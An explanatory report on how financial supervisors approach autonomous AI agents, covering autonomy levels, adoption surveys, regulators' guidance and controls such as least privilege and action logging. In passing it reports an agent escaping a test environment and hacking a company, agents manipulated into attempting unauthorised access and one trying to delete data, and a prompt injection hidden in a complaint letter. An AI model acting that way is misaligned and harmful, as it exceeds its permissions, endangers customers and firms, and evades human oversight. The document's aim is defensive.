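# Supervisory principles for autonomous AI agents in financial firms

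## AI agents in financial firms and how regulators oversee them

An AI agent is a software system that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and carries them out itself, using tools such as databases, e-mail and order-entry systems. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can analyse and produce language. Within about two years, banks, brokers and asset managers have started using agents in software development, compliance, customer service and, to a small extent, trading.

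Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, wrote most of their rules before AI agents existed. They must now decide when an agent has to stop or ask a human, who must be told about a failure and how soon, who is responsible for the result, and how agents may deal with one another in markets. They can write detailed rules or set supervisory principles, which are outcomes or standards that every firm must meet but can choose how to meet.

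### What makes a system an agent

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities across countries, defines agentic AI broadly in the glossary of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The term covers systems that perform complex, extended tasks on their own, often deciding and acting with little human oversight. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives a more precise test, under which a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to seek human input. This freedom to choose how to reach a set goal is called goal-oriented autonomy.

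A fixed trading algorithm fails the test even though it acts very quickly and without a person. For example, a program that cuts a large sell order into equal slices and sends one to the exchange every five minutes follows steps its programmer chose beforehand. It cannot decide to read the news, try another exchange or ask a trader what to do. The distinction is less clear for trading programs that learn their tactics by trial and error, because they pick from a fixed set of orders but use tactics that nobody wrote down.

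A credit-scoring model does even less. It takes in data about a loan applicant and returns a number, and the bank's lending process handles the remaining steps. Firms have used such models for many years, along with rules-based systems for spotting fraud. Mills notes that many of these systems had narrow tasks and behaved predictably once in use.

A chatbot that only answers questions may run on the same language model as an agent, but the two differ in what the firm has connected to the model. The chatbot produces text, and the customer or employee who reads it decides what to do next. If the firm gives the chatbot access to the payments system and permission to refund a fee, it can issue the refund itself.

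An agent can change even if no one replaces its underlying model. In its final guidance of October 2026, the FSB noted that an agent's actions and capabilities can shift when it gains new tools or receives new prompts (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). An agent that passed its tests in March may therefore have quite different capabilities by June.

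### Three agents at work

Suppose a portfolio manager tells an agent to halve a holding of 500,000 shares by Friday without pushing the price down. The agent looks up recent trading volumes, chooses where to sell and in what sizes, sends the first orders and watches the price. If the price slips, it may wait or move to another exchange. Or it may keep the shares and sell a futures contract that offsets the risk of holding them. That would cut the firm's exposure, which may have been the manager's goal, but the manager asked it to sell shares and may not have wanted a futures position.

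The second agent works in compliance. Banks run monitoring software that flags payments resembling money laundering. Most of the alerts are false alarms, and they pile up in a queue that the agent is told to clear. For each alert, the agent pulls the customer's file and payment history, searches company registers and news reports, and compares the payment with the customer's stated business. It then writes a note with its reasons and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator. A wrongly closed alert is hard to notice because the case leaves the queue.

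The third agent handles complaints. A customer writes that the bank charged an overdraft fee twice. The agent reads the message, finds both charges in the account, checks the refund policy, pays the money back, writes to the customer and closes the case. If it has misread the policy, it may repeat the mistake with every customer who has the same problem before anyone checks its work.

### A scale of autonomy

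A firm can decide how much each of these agents does on its own. It can let the complaints agent pay refunds without approval, require an employee to approve each one, or use the same software only to summarise letters. Mills sorts these arrangements into five levels, adapted from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, and names each after the role left to the person.

| Level | Role of the person | Division of work | In the complaint case |
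|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person does the task and uses AI as a tool | An employee asks for a summary of the letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | Person and system plan and act together | They go through the account and draft a reply together |
| 3 | Consultant | The system leads and recommends; the person guides and decides | The system proposes a remedy and asks about doubtful points |
| 4 | Approver | The system prepares or starts actions; the person authorises key steps | The system prepares the refund and an employee releases it |
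| 5 | Observer | The system acts continuously within preset limits; the person monitors | The system pays refunds up to a limit and an employee reads the log |

The word "consultant" invites a misreading. It describes the person, whom the system consults, and not an AI that gives advice.

The levels apply to each use of an agent, so the same agent can be at level 5 for refunds below £100 and level 4 for larger ones. The Mills review expects few parts of financial services to become fully autonomous. For a supervisor, the largest step is from approver to observer, because an approver can refuse an important action before it happens, while an observer finds out afterwards. The firm's protection then depends on the limits it set beforehand and on how soon somebody notices a problem.

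### How far firms have gone

The widest survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (April 2026). Its 628 respondents, from 151 jurisdictions, were 352 financial firms plus AI vendors and public authorities. Of the financial firms, 52% were actively adopting agentic AI: 29% were running pilots, and 23% were scaling it up or using it to reshape their business. Adoption was higher among young financial technology companies (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). These stages measure how widely a firm uses agents but not how freely the agents act, since a firm can roll out thousands of agents that all need approval before they act.

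The FSB's June 2026 draft describes a cautious pilot at a financial institution. The institution gave a few agents simple operational tasks and kept them away from financial accounts, customers and anything that required legal or regulatory compliance. Staff ran the same tasks at different times to see whether performance varied. They also tried to push an agent into forbidden actions, such as trying to access financial accounts.

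Better evidence on autonomy comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the central bank and the FCA published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms described what their agents were allowed to do, and since one firm can run several kinds, the shares overlap:

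- 80% used agents to support decisions;
- 46% had systems that could execute actions within predefined rules;
- 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions;
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

The share of firms with genuine agents that act without approval could lie anywhere between 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, and nearly half. The 46% figure covers systems that execute actions under set rules, and some of these probably run at the observer level within narrow limits. Others may hardly be agents at all because, as Mills warns, people increasingly apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy.

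Loose definitions would also explain much of the gap between this survey and one from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group. CIO Dive reports a June 2026 finding from the Alliance that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The figures are compatible only if "autonomy" in the Alliance's survey includes a good deal of rule-bound execution.

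Adoption figures depend as much on which firms are surveyed as on how agentic AI is defined, as two surveys from Hong Kong show. The city's Securities and Futures Commission questioned 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reports that 30% (six groups) already used agentic AI and 25% (five) were piloting it. They used it mainly to retrieve data, draft text, develop software and run operational workflows, with some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* (2026). The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research ran a survey and interviews between January and July and found that only 13% of financial institutions had implemented agentic AI, while 56% planned to (Zhou, *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, 2026).

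The sources agree more on the most sensitive uses. No more than 9% of the British firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16%, or 34% with plans included. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that in trading, firms mostly gave autonomous AI lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

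The British figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. They also cannot show a trend in the use of agents, because agents were effectively absent from surveys two years earlier. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share of firms using AI of any kind at 75%, compared with 86% in 2026, but the two figures come from different sets of respondents.

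Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it. While 94% had firm-wide AI policies, only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems. This matters for firms' readiness for the observer level, where the observer has to rely on monitoring.

### How financial supervision works

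Supervisors have several tools for influencing how firms use agents, some more binding than others. The example is again the complaints agent, here at a British bank.

A supervisor can act only within the powers that a legislature has given it. The FCA gets its powers mainly from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, with others from competition, consumer and anti-money-laundering law. Most of this legislation applies to banks whatever technology they use. The European Union also has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act, which applies well beyond finance.

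Under the law, the supervisor writes rules that specify what a firm must do and leave little to interpretation. FCA rules, for instance, generally give a bank eight weeks to send a complainant its final response or explain the delay. Anyone can check whether the agent complied by comparing the date of the complaint with the date of the reply.

A principle also binds the firm, but it specifies a result and leaves the method open. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If the agent replies within a week but misleads the customer about a right to compensation, the bank has met the eight-week rule and still breached the Duty. Principles work better than rules for technology that nobody foresaw, but they leave firms less certain of what is required. A firm may learn that its reading was too generous only when the supervisor disagrees.

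Guidance explains how a supervisor understands its rules and principles, or what it regards as good practice. A firm may usually depart from it, but should expect to explain why. Examples include the Bank of England's Supervisory Statement 1/23, on how banks should test and control their models, and the American guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised in April 2026. Firms tend to like this approach. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that, at discussions in late 2025, firms' representatives said principles and supervisory statements left them room to innovate, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Firms have an obvious interest in avoiding such rules, but their representatives also told the Bank that their usual ways of validating models would not last as agents spread.

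Supervisors examine firms to find out what they actually do. Their staff request documents, question managers and inspect records, continuously at some firms and only when something looks wrong at others. An examiner reviewing the complaints agent might ask for its test results, its refund limit, a sample of closed cases and the name of the manager responsible. Much of this work is confidential and ends with an instruction to fix a weakness, often before customers have lost anything.

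Supervisors take enforcement action when they believe a firm has broken a binding requirement. Depending on their powers, they can fine the firm, order compensation, restrict its business or ban individuals from the industry. Cases can take years, so enforcement deters other firms more than it helps stop an agent that is currently going wrong.

### The main authorities

Two of the bodies that shape policy on AI in finance have no direct power over firms. The FSB brings together national authorities and international standard-setters, and its charter makes its decisions non-binding. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of securities regulators, sets standards that its members write into their own rules. In May 2026 it published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets.

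In the UK, the Bank of England supervises banks and insurers for financial soundness through its Prudential Regulation Authority and also watches over the stability of the financial system as a whole. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Both institutions supervise large banks.

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, supervises the companies that own banks as well as many state-chartered banks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is both the central bank and the supervisor of the whole financial sector. In the European Union, national authorities supervise most investment firms, while the European Securities and Markets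 Authority (ESMA) drafts common technical standards, issues guidelines and directly supervises a few kinds of firm, such as credit rating agencies.

An international bank that uses one trading agent in London, New York and Singapore has to satisfy several regulators at once. Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables complained that differences between the British, American and European approaches raised their costs and kept them from extending AI uses across borders.

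## Whether existing financial rules are enough for AI agents

All of these authorities already have rules that cover AI agents, because a bank's duties still apply when it uses one. If its complaints agent misleads a customer, the bank has breached the same duty as if a clerk had done so. The disagreement is over whether supervisors should rely on these rules or write principles specifically for agents.

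The argument that existing rules are enough has three premises. First, financial rules are technology-neutral, meaning they set out a firm's duties to its customers and the market whatever tools it uses. Second, the firm is liable for the result whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent produced it. Third, detailed rules about a technology soon go out of date. On this view, supervisors need no agent-specific principles and should enforce the rules they have.

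Much of the industry holds some version of this view. In its July 2026 response to the FSB's consultation on AI, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and securities firms, asked the FSB to keep its practices principles-based and technology-neutral and to avoid prescription (GFMA, 2026). The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also favours the regulators' neutral approach over new regimes for AI. It says that plenty of regulatory support exists, and that the problem is that firms struggle to find it and apply it consistently.

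Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England is the most senior person to doubt that existing rules are enough. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that authorities must keep asking whether technology-neutral frameworks remain sufficient. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said.

### Are the rules really neutral?

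Technology-neutral rules have the practical advantage that nobody has to define an AI agent. If supervisors wrote stricter principles for agents, firms would have a reason to call their systems something else. The adoption surveys use very different notions of autonomy, which shows how easily firms could do this. A neutral rule also covers a program that follows fixed steps and underpays 10,000 customers, who lose the same money as they would if an agent had made the error.

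But a rule that doesn't mention technology can still depend on assumptions about it. Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve every payment above £5,000, and a supervisor accepts this as a safeguard because a person looks at each payment. If an agent then prepares 400 such payments an hour, the employee can click through them without properly checking each one, and the bank can still comply with its own policy. Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale also shaped the FSB's June recommendations on oversight. Model validation has a similar weakness because it assumes that a system won't change after the bank tests it, but an agent might.

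Regulators have departed from technology-neutral rules before, when a technology made their assumptions untrue. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. No equivalent rule exists for people trading by telephone, who could never place enough orders to need one.

The view that technology-neutral rules are enough is hardest to reconcile with what American bank supervisors did in April 2026. When they revised their model risk guidance (the Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2), they excluded agentic AI and promised a request for information, which is a public call for evidence that imposes no duties. A fully neutral framework would not exclude a particular technology. Defenders of the view can correctly reply that guidance is only one layer, and that a bank's underlying legal duty to operate safely still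 covers its agents. But the bank has no official guidance on how to meet that duty for an agent, even though it has guidance for the ordinary credit model the agent might operate.

### What liability can and cannot do

A strong argument for holding the firm liable is that it knows its agent better than any supervisor can and, because it would have to pay for the damage, has a reason to find the right controls. Liability also works for systems that nobody has invented yet. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, took this approach in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), saying the FCA would hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing through the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business. But she also said that agentic AI brings new risks, mainly because it can act so quickly.

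Speed matters because liability mostly takes effect after the harm. That is tolerable when a complaints agent refuses a valid refund, since the bank can find the customers and pay them. It is much less tolerable when a trading agent sells into a falling market, because the buyers will not return the shares. The FSB acknowledged in its June draft that overriding or repairing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". *Stephen T independent response*, one of the comments on the consultation, highlights this passage.

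Liability also covers only losses that someone can trace to a particular firm. For example, agents at twenty asset managers might read the same news and sell the same bonds within a minute. Even if each agent stays within its limits and each manager has a sensible explanation, the price could collapse, and a pension fund that had to sell that afternoon would have nobody to claim against. Fines and compensation give each firm a reason to control its own agent, but little reason to worry about the other nineteen. Breeden therefore argued that financial stability authorities, which used to ask whether a firm could use its models well, must now also ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain the results.

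Consumers may also use agents that financial firms do not own. In an FCA survey of more than 5,000 British consumers for the Mills review, 20% said they would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they had set. Some of these agents will come from technology companies. If such an agent moves a customer's savings into a worse account, the bank that made the transfer will have followed a valid instruction, and the company that sold the agent may be outside the FCA's remit. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability for mistaken transactions among the open questions about payments made by agents. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to them.

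Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, thinks the question "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer and more important as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. She sees this as a reason for firms to build accountability in from the start. The difficulty is also a reason to doubt that the word "liable" does much by itself to settle who is responsible.

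### How quickly rules go out of date

Breeden is sceptical of the neutral framework, but she also provided the best figures in its favour. Using measurements by the research group METR, she said that the length of software task that leading AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. If a rule took two years to go from first draft to coming into force, that length would double six times at the four-month pace. Agents could then handle tasks 64 times as long as when drafting began.

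In its June draft, the FSB told firms to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", but it had dropped the idea by October. Regulators can revise guidance that quickly. If a legislature had written the same phrase into a statute, firms would still be building controls around it.

The industry concludes too much from such cases, though. They show that it is unwise for rules to specify details of the technology, such as a type of model or a testing method. Many detailed rules last well because they cover something other than the technology. The FCA's eight-week limit for answering complaints applied just as well before chatbots existed, since it limits how long a customer waits. A deadline for reporting an agent's failure would last just as well, as would a principle that firms must decide beforehand when an agent has to ask for approval. A firm might move that threshold as agents improve, but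 it would still need one.

### What remains of the case for waiting

Together, the three premises support avoiding detailed supervisory rules about agent technology, but they do not rule out principles written for agents. The industry is less united on this than its slogans suggest. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission from the body that promotes British-based financial services, reports that members need "targeted clarity" on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to particular uses, especially where a firm depends on a long chain of suppliers that includes unregulated technology companies. Some members would welcome non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others insist that any further clarification should respond to a clearly defined problem supported by evidence.

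That demand for evidence is a better argument for waiting than neutrality is. Very few firms let agents act with broad autonomy, so supervisors writing principles now would have little experience of how agents fail in finance. Their principles might address the wrong failures and give firms false confidence that they had dealt with the risk.

Events outside finance have weakened this argument somewhat. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA says this was one of several incidents that heightened policymakers' concerns about systems getting around safeguards. The incident is good evidence of what an agent may do when its restrictions fail, but banks mostly give their agents narrower tasks and fewer permissions, so it is poor evidence of how often a bank's restrictions would fail.

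The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January that it was not confident the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do.

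The risk of waiting for evidence depends on what the agent does. A supervisor who waits a year to see how agents that handle complaints go wrong can still have firms correct the mistakes. With agents that trade or send payments, waiting for evidence means waiting for losses that may be permanent. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest for these uses, which firms have so far adopted least.

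### What the authorities have published

Financial authorities have not clearly taken either side on whether existing rules are enough for AI agents. Most call their approach technology-neutral but have still published texts about agents. These texts vary in how much they bind firms and how specifically they address agents, and hardly any are both binding and specific.

The European Union's AI Act binds firms most strictly. It imposes heavy duties on uses it classifies as high-risk, including human oversight, record-keeping and risk management. The main financial uses on its high-risk list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states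 agreed on a new start date of 2 December 2027. The separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system kept its August 2026 start date for chatbots.

The Act classifies systems by their purpose, and their autonomy has little effect on the category. An agent that decides on consumer loans and a scoring model that only returns a number are both high-risk. An agent that trades bonds without human approval is on neither financial list. Europe's rules on trading and on banks' computer systems do apply to it, but whether these older, general rules are enough is disputed.

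**Britain.** The FCA has kept to existing rules and is adding explanations. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five British bodies that had produced material on AI in finance within 18 months, each with different legal tools, and its entry for the FCA reads "No new AI rules". The Mills review left that position largely intact. As Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review* points out, Mills did not recommend a standalone regime for AI in retail finance. FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) gives his seven recommendations to the board:

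- secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that do not;
- strengthen coordination and oversight across the system;
- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks;
- expand the AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the FCA's support;
- enable the foundations for agentic finance;
- build a supervisory model in which the FCA itself uses AI agents;
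- develop a trusted public-interest service that uses AI to improve people's financial capability.

Only the recommendation on autonomous models directly calls for the FCA to reconsider its frameworks, and any changes would depend on the results of monitoring. The most immediate recommendation concerns the regulatory perimeter, because guidance to banks will not help if the company that supplies a customer's agent has no duty to follow it. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA committed to reviewing the perimeter within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. The senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty stay as they are, though the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

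The FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. It draws its examples from supervision, contact with the industry and the AI Lab. This is close to what some of TheCityUK's members wanted. A collection of examples helps firms trying to comply, but gives the FCA less to enforce than a rule or formal guidance would.

The Bank of England has gone further in speeches than in policy. Breeden said that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability "may be needed", and that the Bank was exploring the subject with the FCA and a group of outside experts. CNA's headline in June overstated this as a signal of new rules.

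In the United States, bank supervisors have set aside the question of AI agents, but FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 lists several risks that agents pose for brokers. An agent may act without a person checking, or go beyond its user's intentions and authority. Its chain of steps may be hard to trace afterwards, and it may mishandle sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge that a specialised task requires, and one trained on a badly chosen reward may make decisions that harm investors.

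This list is more useful than most because an examiner could turn each risk into a question. A broker that cannot reconstruct why its agent sold a client's shares, for example, has a specific weakness to fix. But the report creates no new legal obligations, and FINRA regards its ordinary rules on supervision and record-keeping as technology-neutral. Brokers can see from the list what worries their regulator, but they still have to work out which controls would be adequate.

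**Singapore.** In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all the financial institutions it regulates. The guidelines expressly cover AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters and apply controls from development to retirement. MAS proposed a twelve-month transition period after it issues the final version. MAS does not fine a firm merely for departing from its guidelines, but it considers compliance when judging how risky the firm is, which affects how closely it supervises the firm.

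**International bodies.** IOSCO wrote its May 2026 toolkit for securities regulators. It can help a regulator examine a broker's AI agent, but it gives the broker no duties until that regulator turns some of it into national rules. The FSB instead wrote for firms directly, although it has no authority over them. The FSB's work shows Singapore's influence, since Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the group that prepared it.

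### What the FSB changed between June and October

The FSB published its consultation draft on 10 June 2026 and its final report on 15 October. Both have the same structure of 12 practices, which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists in full. Four concern firm-wide governance, such as board oversight and the assignment of responsibilities. The other eight cover the life cycle of an AI system, including the first risk assessment, testing, human oversight, cyber security and dependence on outside suppliers.

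The practices' legal status did not change either. In the draft, the FSB called them a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard, but it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. It added that following them does not excuse a firm from local law. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) made the draft sound more forceful than that. The final practices are also voluntary, and smaller firms or those with low-risk uses may apply only the relevant parts.

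The FSB changed its treatment of agents in the opposite direction to what GFMA wanted. It said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of the comments it received, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks and controls involved. According to CNA, the final report describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. It also advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB replaced the "synthetic employees" passage with a warning that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT reports that the revisions also covered documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

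The FSB's advice on triggers suggests that guidance can be both specific to agents and flexible. The advice would make little sense for a credit-scoring model, which never has to ask anyone anything, but it prescribes no technology and lets each firm choose its own triggers. The FSB evidently sees no contradiction, since it gives this advice while describing its general approach as proportionate and technology-neutral.

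It also gave a concrete reason for caution. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer discovered this before any customer could be harmed. A firm that relied on its general duty to manage risk might have run the same test, but that duty would not have specified it.

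| Text | Force for a firm | What it contains on agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law; most duties for high-risk financial uses start in December 2027 | Covers agents used for listed purposes, such as consumer credit |
| FCA's existing rules and good practice publication (October 2026) | The rules bind; the examples do not | Applies general duties to agents |
| MAS guidelines (proposed November 2025) | Departures count in MAS's risk assessment | Includes agents in general controls for AI |
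| American model risk guidance, SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Guidance for banks | Leaves agents out of scope |
| FINRA oversight report (December 2025) | No new obligations | Lists risks specific to agents |
| Mills review (July 2026) | Recommendations to the FCA's board | Proposes monitoring autonomy and adapting frameworks |
| IOSCO toolkit (May 2026) | Addressed to regulators | Helps regulators supervise AI in capital markets |
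| FSB final report (October 2026) | Voluntary | Advises approval triggers and closer oversight of risky uses |

### Where the texts agree and what they leave open

Binding rules contain little that is specific to AI agents, and the texts written specifically for agents are voluntary. But voluntary practices can gain force when supervisors start asking about them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the 12 practices as a consolidation of what major financial regulators already expect, and as likely to influence how supervisors work. For example, an examiner in London or Singapore can ask a bank which triggers it has set for its payments agent. A bank that has no answer will have trouble showing that it manages its risks properly, as binding rules require.

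The authorities largely agree on the basics. They expect the firm to remain responsible for what its AI does, and they want senior people to oversee it. They also generally accept that controls should be stricter where a mistake would do more harm, and that firms should keep checking a system after launch. Only about half of firms in the British survey reported such monitoring, so many would have to do more than they do now to meet even these basic expectations.

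The agreement does not extend to standards an examiner could measure. No authority has set an amount of money, a number of transactions or an error rate at which an agent must stop and ask. Two banks could both follow the FSB's advice, one with a trigger at £100 and the other at £100,000, and neither could tell from the published texts whether its choice was reasonable. The texts also do not specify how quickly a firm must be able to halt an agent, or how often it must prove that it can. Stephen T asked the FSB to require tested deactivation for important or high-risk agents, one of five additions meant to "convert an aspiration into an examinable control".

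The rules on reporting are nearly as vague. The AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, but that deadline would cover only some failures of a lending agent and very few failures of a trading agent. A British firm must already tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. If a complaints agent exceeds its refund limit for an hour before an employee stops it, the firm has to guess whether it must report the incident.

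The texts have the least detail on agents that deal with one another. When a customer's agent negotiates with a bank's agent, no authority has set rules for how either must identify itself, prove it is allowed to act or leave a record that both sides can check. Breeden warned that AI companies and payment systems were each developing their own protocols for such dealings, which could result in a set of closed networks. The companies would then have settled these questions in their software before any supervisor had consulted on them.

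## Who is responsible for what an agent does

Suppose a bank's payments agent sends £40,000 to the wrong supplier. The bank has to find out whether it had allowed the agent to make such a payment (authority) and show which agent sent the money and on whose instruction (attribution). Some person or firm also has to answer for the loss (responsibility). People often call all three "accountability", but a bank can manage one and fail at the others. For example, it may have a complete record of a payment that no agent should have been able to make, or a named executive in charge of AI but no way to tell which of its 300 agents sent the money.

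Financial authorities agree that a firm is responsible for what its agents do. Deciding which person inside the firm is responsible is harder, and the answer depends partly on how well the firm limited the agent's authority and recorded its actions.

### Limiting an agent's authority

The basic controls are a unique identity for each agent, a written scope, and the fewest permissions the task requires (least privilege).

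The scope of the complaints agent that can refund up to £100 would specify the task, the products and the limit. The agent needs to read complaint files and account histories and to credit accounts with an open complaint, but not to change a customer's address or send money to another bank. If a fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint letter to transfer the balance abroad, the agent may try to obey, but the payment system will reject the transfer because the agent's identity does not have permission to make one.

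The FSB's June draft recommended least privilege for agents and for any sub-agents they start. In its July response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase argued that firms also need to check individual actions, because an agent chooses its own tools and steps. The bank would therefore ask what action is permitted, under what circumstances, on whose authority and with what evidence. It would also determine whether an agent acts in its own right, on behalf of a particular person or as a privileged part of the computer system. The distinction matters because an agent that works for a junior trader should have no more rights than the trader. Otherwise the trader could use the agent to do things the trader is not allowed to do directly.

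JPMorgan described controls it is still building and gave no results. It also acknowledged that many of these practices are new and that firms apply them unevenly.

*Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking individual actions. Its design starts from the observation that an agent can have correct information and still lack permission to act on it. In one real failure at a digital-asset platform, an earlier customer-service system used the general fee schedule to answer a question about a customer's own fees. The customer was on a different fee tier, and the system had no current record of it.

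The SAGE-Fin design treats whatever the model writes as a proposal. If an agent proposes buying shares, a program with fixed rules turns the proposal into a structured request that lists the action, its size and the evidence it needs, such as a current price and a check against risk limits. When evidence is missing or out of date, the system limits what the agent may do, for instance by allowing only a simulated trade. When the evidence is complete, it issues a digital receipt for that exact order. The program that sends orders accepts only this type of receipt, so a receipt showing that the firm has set money aside for the trade is not enough. At the moment of sending, the program checks again that the conditions still hold.

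Tang and colleagues tested the rules on 616 cases that they had written themselves. Under the full rules, the system should refuse 587 of them. A static checklist let through 294 of those 587, and a version that checked conditions only when it issued the receipt let through 61. The full version let through none, which was almost inevitable because the same rules defined the right answers. Tang and colleagues accept that this shows only that the software follows its specification. The cases also contained no language-model output, so the test did not measure how well the system would interpret a real agent's proposals. The part that checks replies to customers later ran at the platform, where a team that had not built it reviewed it favourably, but Tang and colleagues could not publish any figures.

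The prototype also cannot stop an agent from using the same receipt twice for the same action. This gap would be serious in payments, because an approved payment could go out twice.

The evidence is thin, but the design suggests to supervisors that a firm should enforce a refund limit in its payment system rather than rely on the agent's written instructions, which the model may not follow. The payment system applies the limit whatever the model does, and an examiner can test it by having the agent request a refund above the limit, such as £101.

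### Recording what an agent did

The FSB's draft suggested that firms record an agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including how the agent interpreted success. Recording that interpretation would have helped the portfolio manager whose agent was told to halve a shareholding and might have bought futures instead. The log would show that the agent had understood the goal as cutting the firm's exposure.

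Logs become harder to follow when one agent instructs another. The manager's agent might ask a second agent for prices and a third to place the orders. If the third agent's log shows only that the order came from another agent, nobody can tell from that log whether a person authorised the trade. JPMorgan proposes records that let the firm reconstruct who authorised each important action, within what scope, and how that authority changed as it passed along the chain. The firm also has to give each agent its own login, since the log can't identify which agent acted if several share one.

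Records of tool calls are more reliable than the agent's stated reasons, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not match what produced its action. For example, the payment system's log is much better evidence that £40,000 left an account at 10:42 than the agent's explanation is.

Identifying another firm's agent is harder still, because the two firms need a common standard. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework that covers agent identity and delegated authority, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

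### The British Senior Managers Regime

In Britain, the Senior Managers Regime links a firm's failure to a named executive. For a failure involving an agent, it works as follows:

1. Before anything goes wrong, the firm divides its business among senior managers, whom the regulator must approve. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out each manager's area.
2. After a failure, the regulator establishes that the firm broke a requirement, such as the Consumer Duty.
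3. It identifies the senior manager whose area included the activity at the time.
4. It must then show that this manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent the breach or stop it from continuing.

As Addleshaw Goddard explains, the regulator can also act against a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under effective control and compliant with regulatory standards. It can do so without first proving a breach by the firm.

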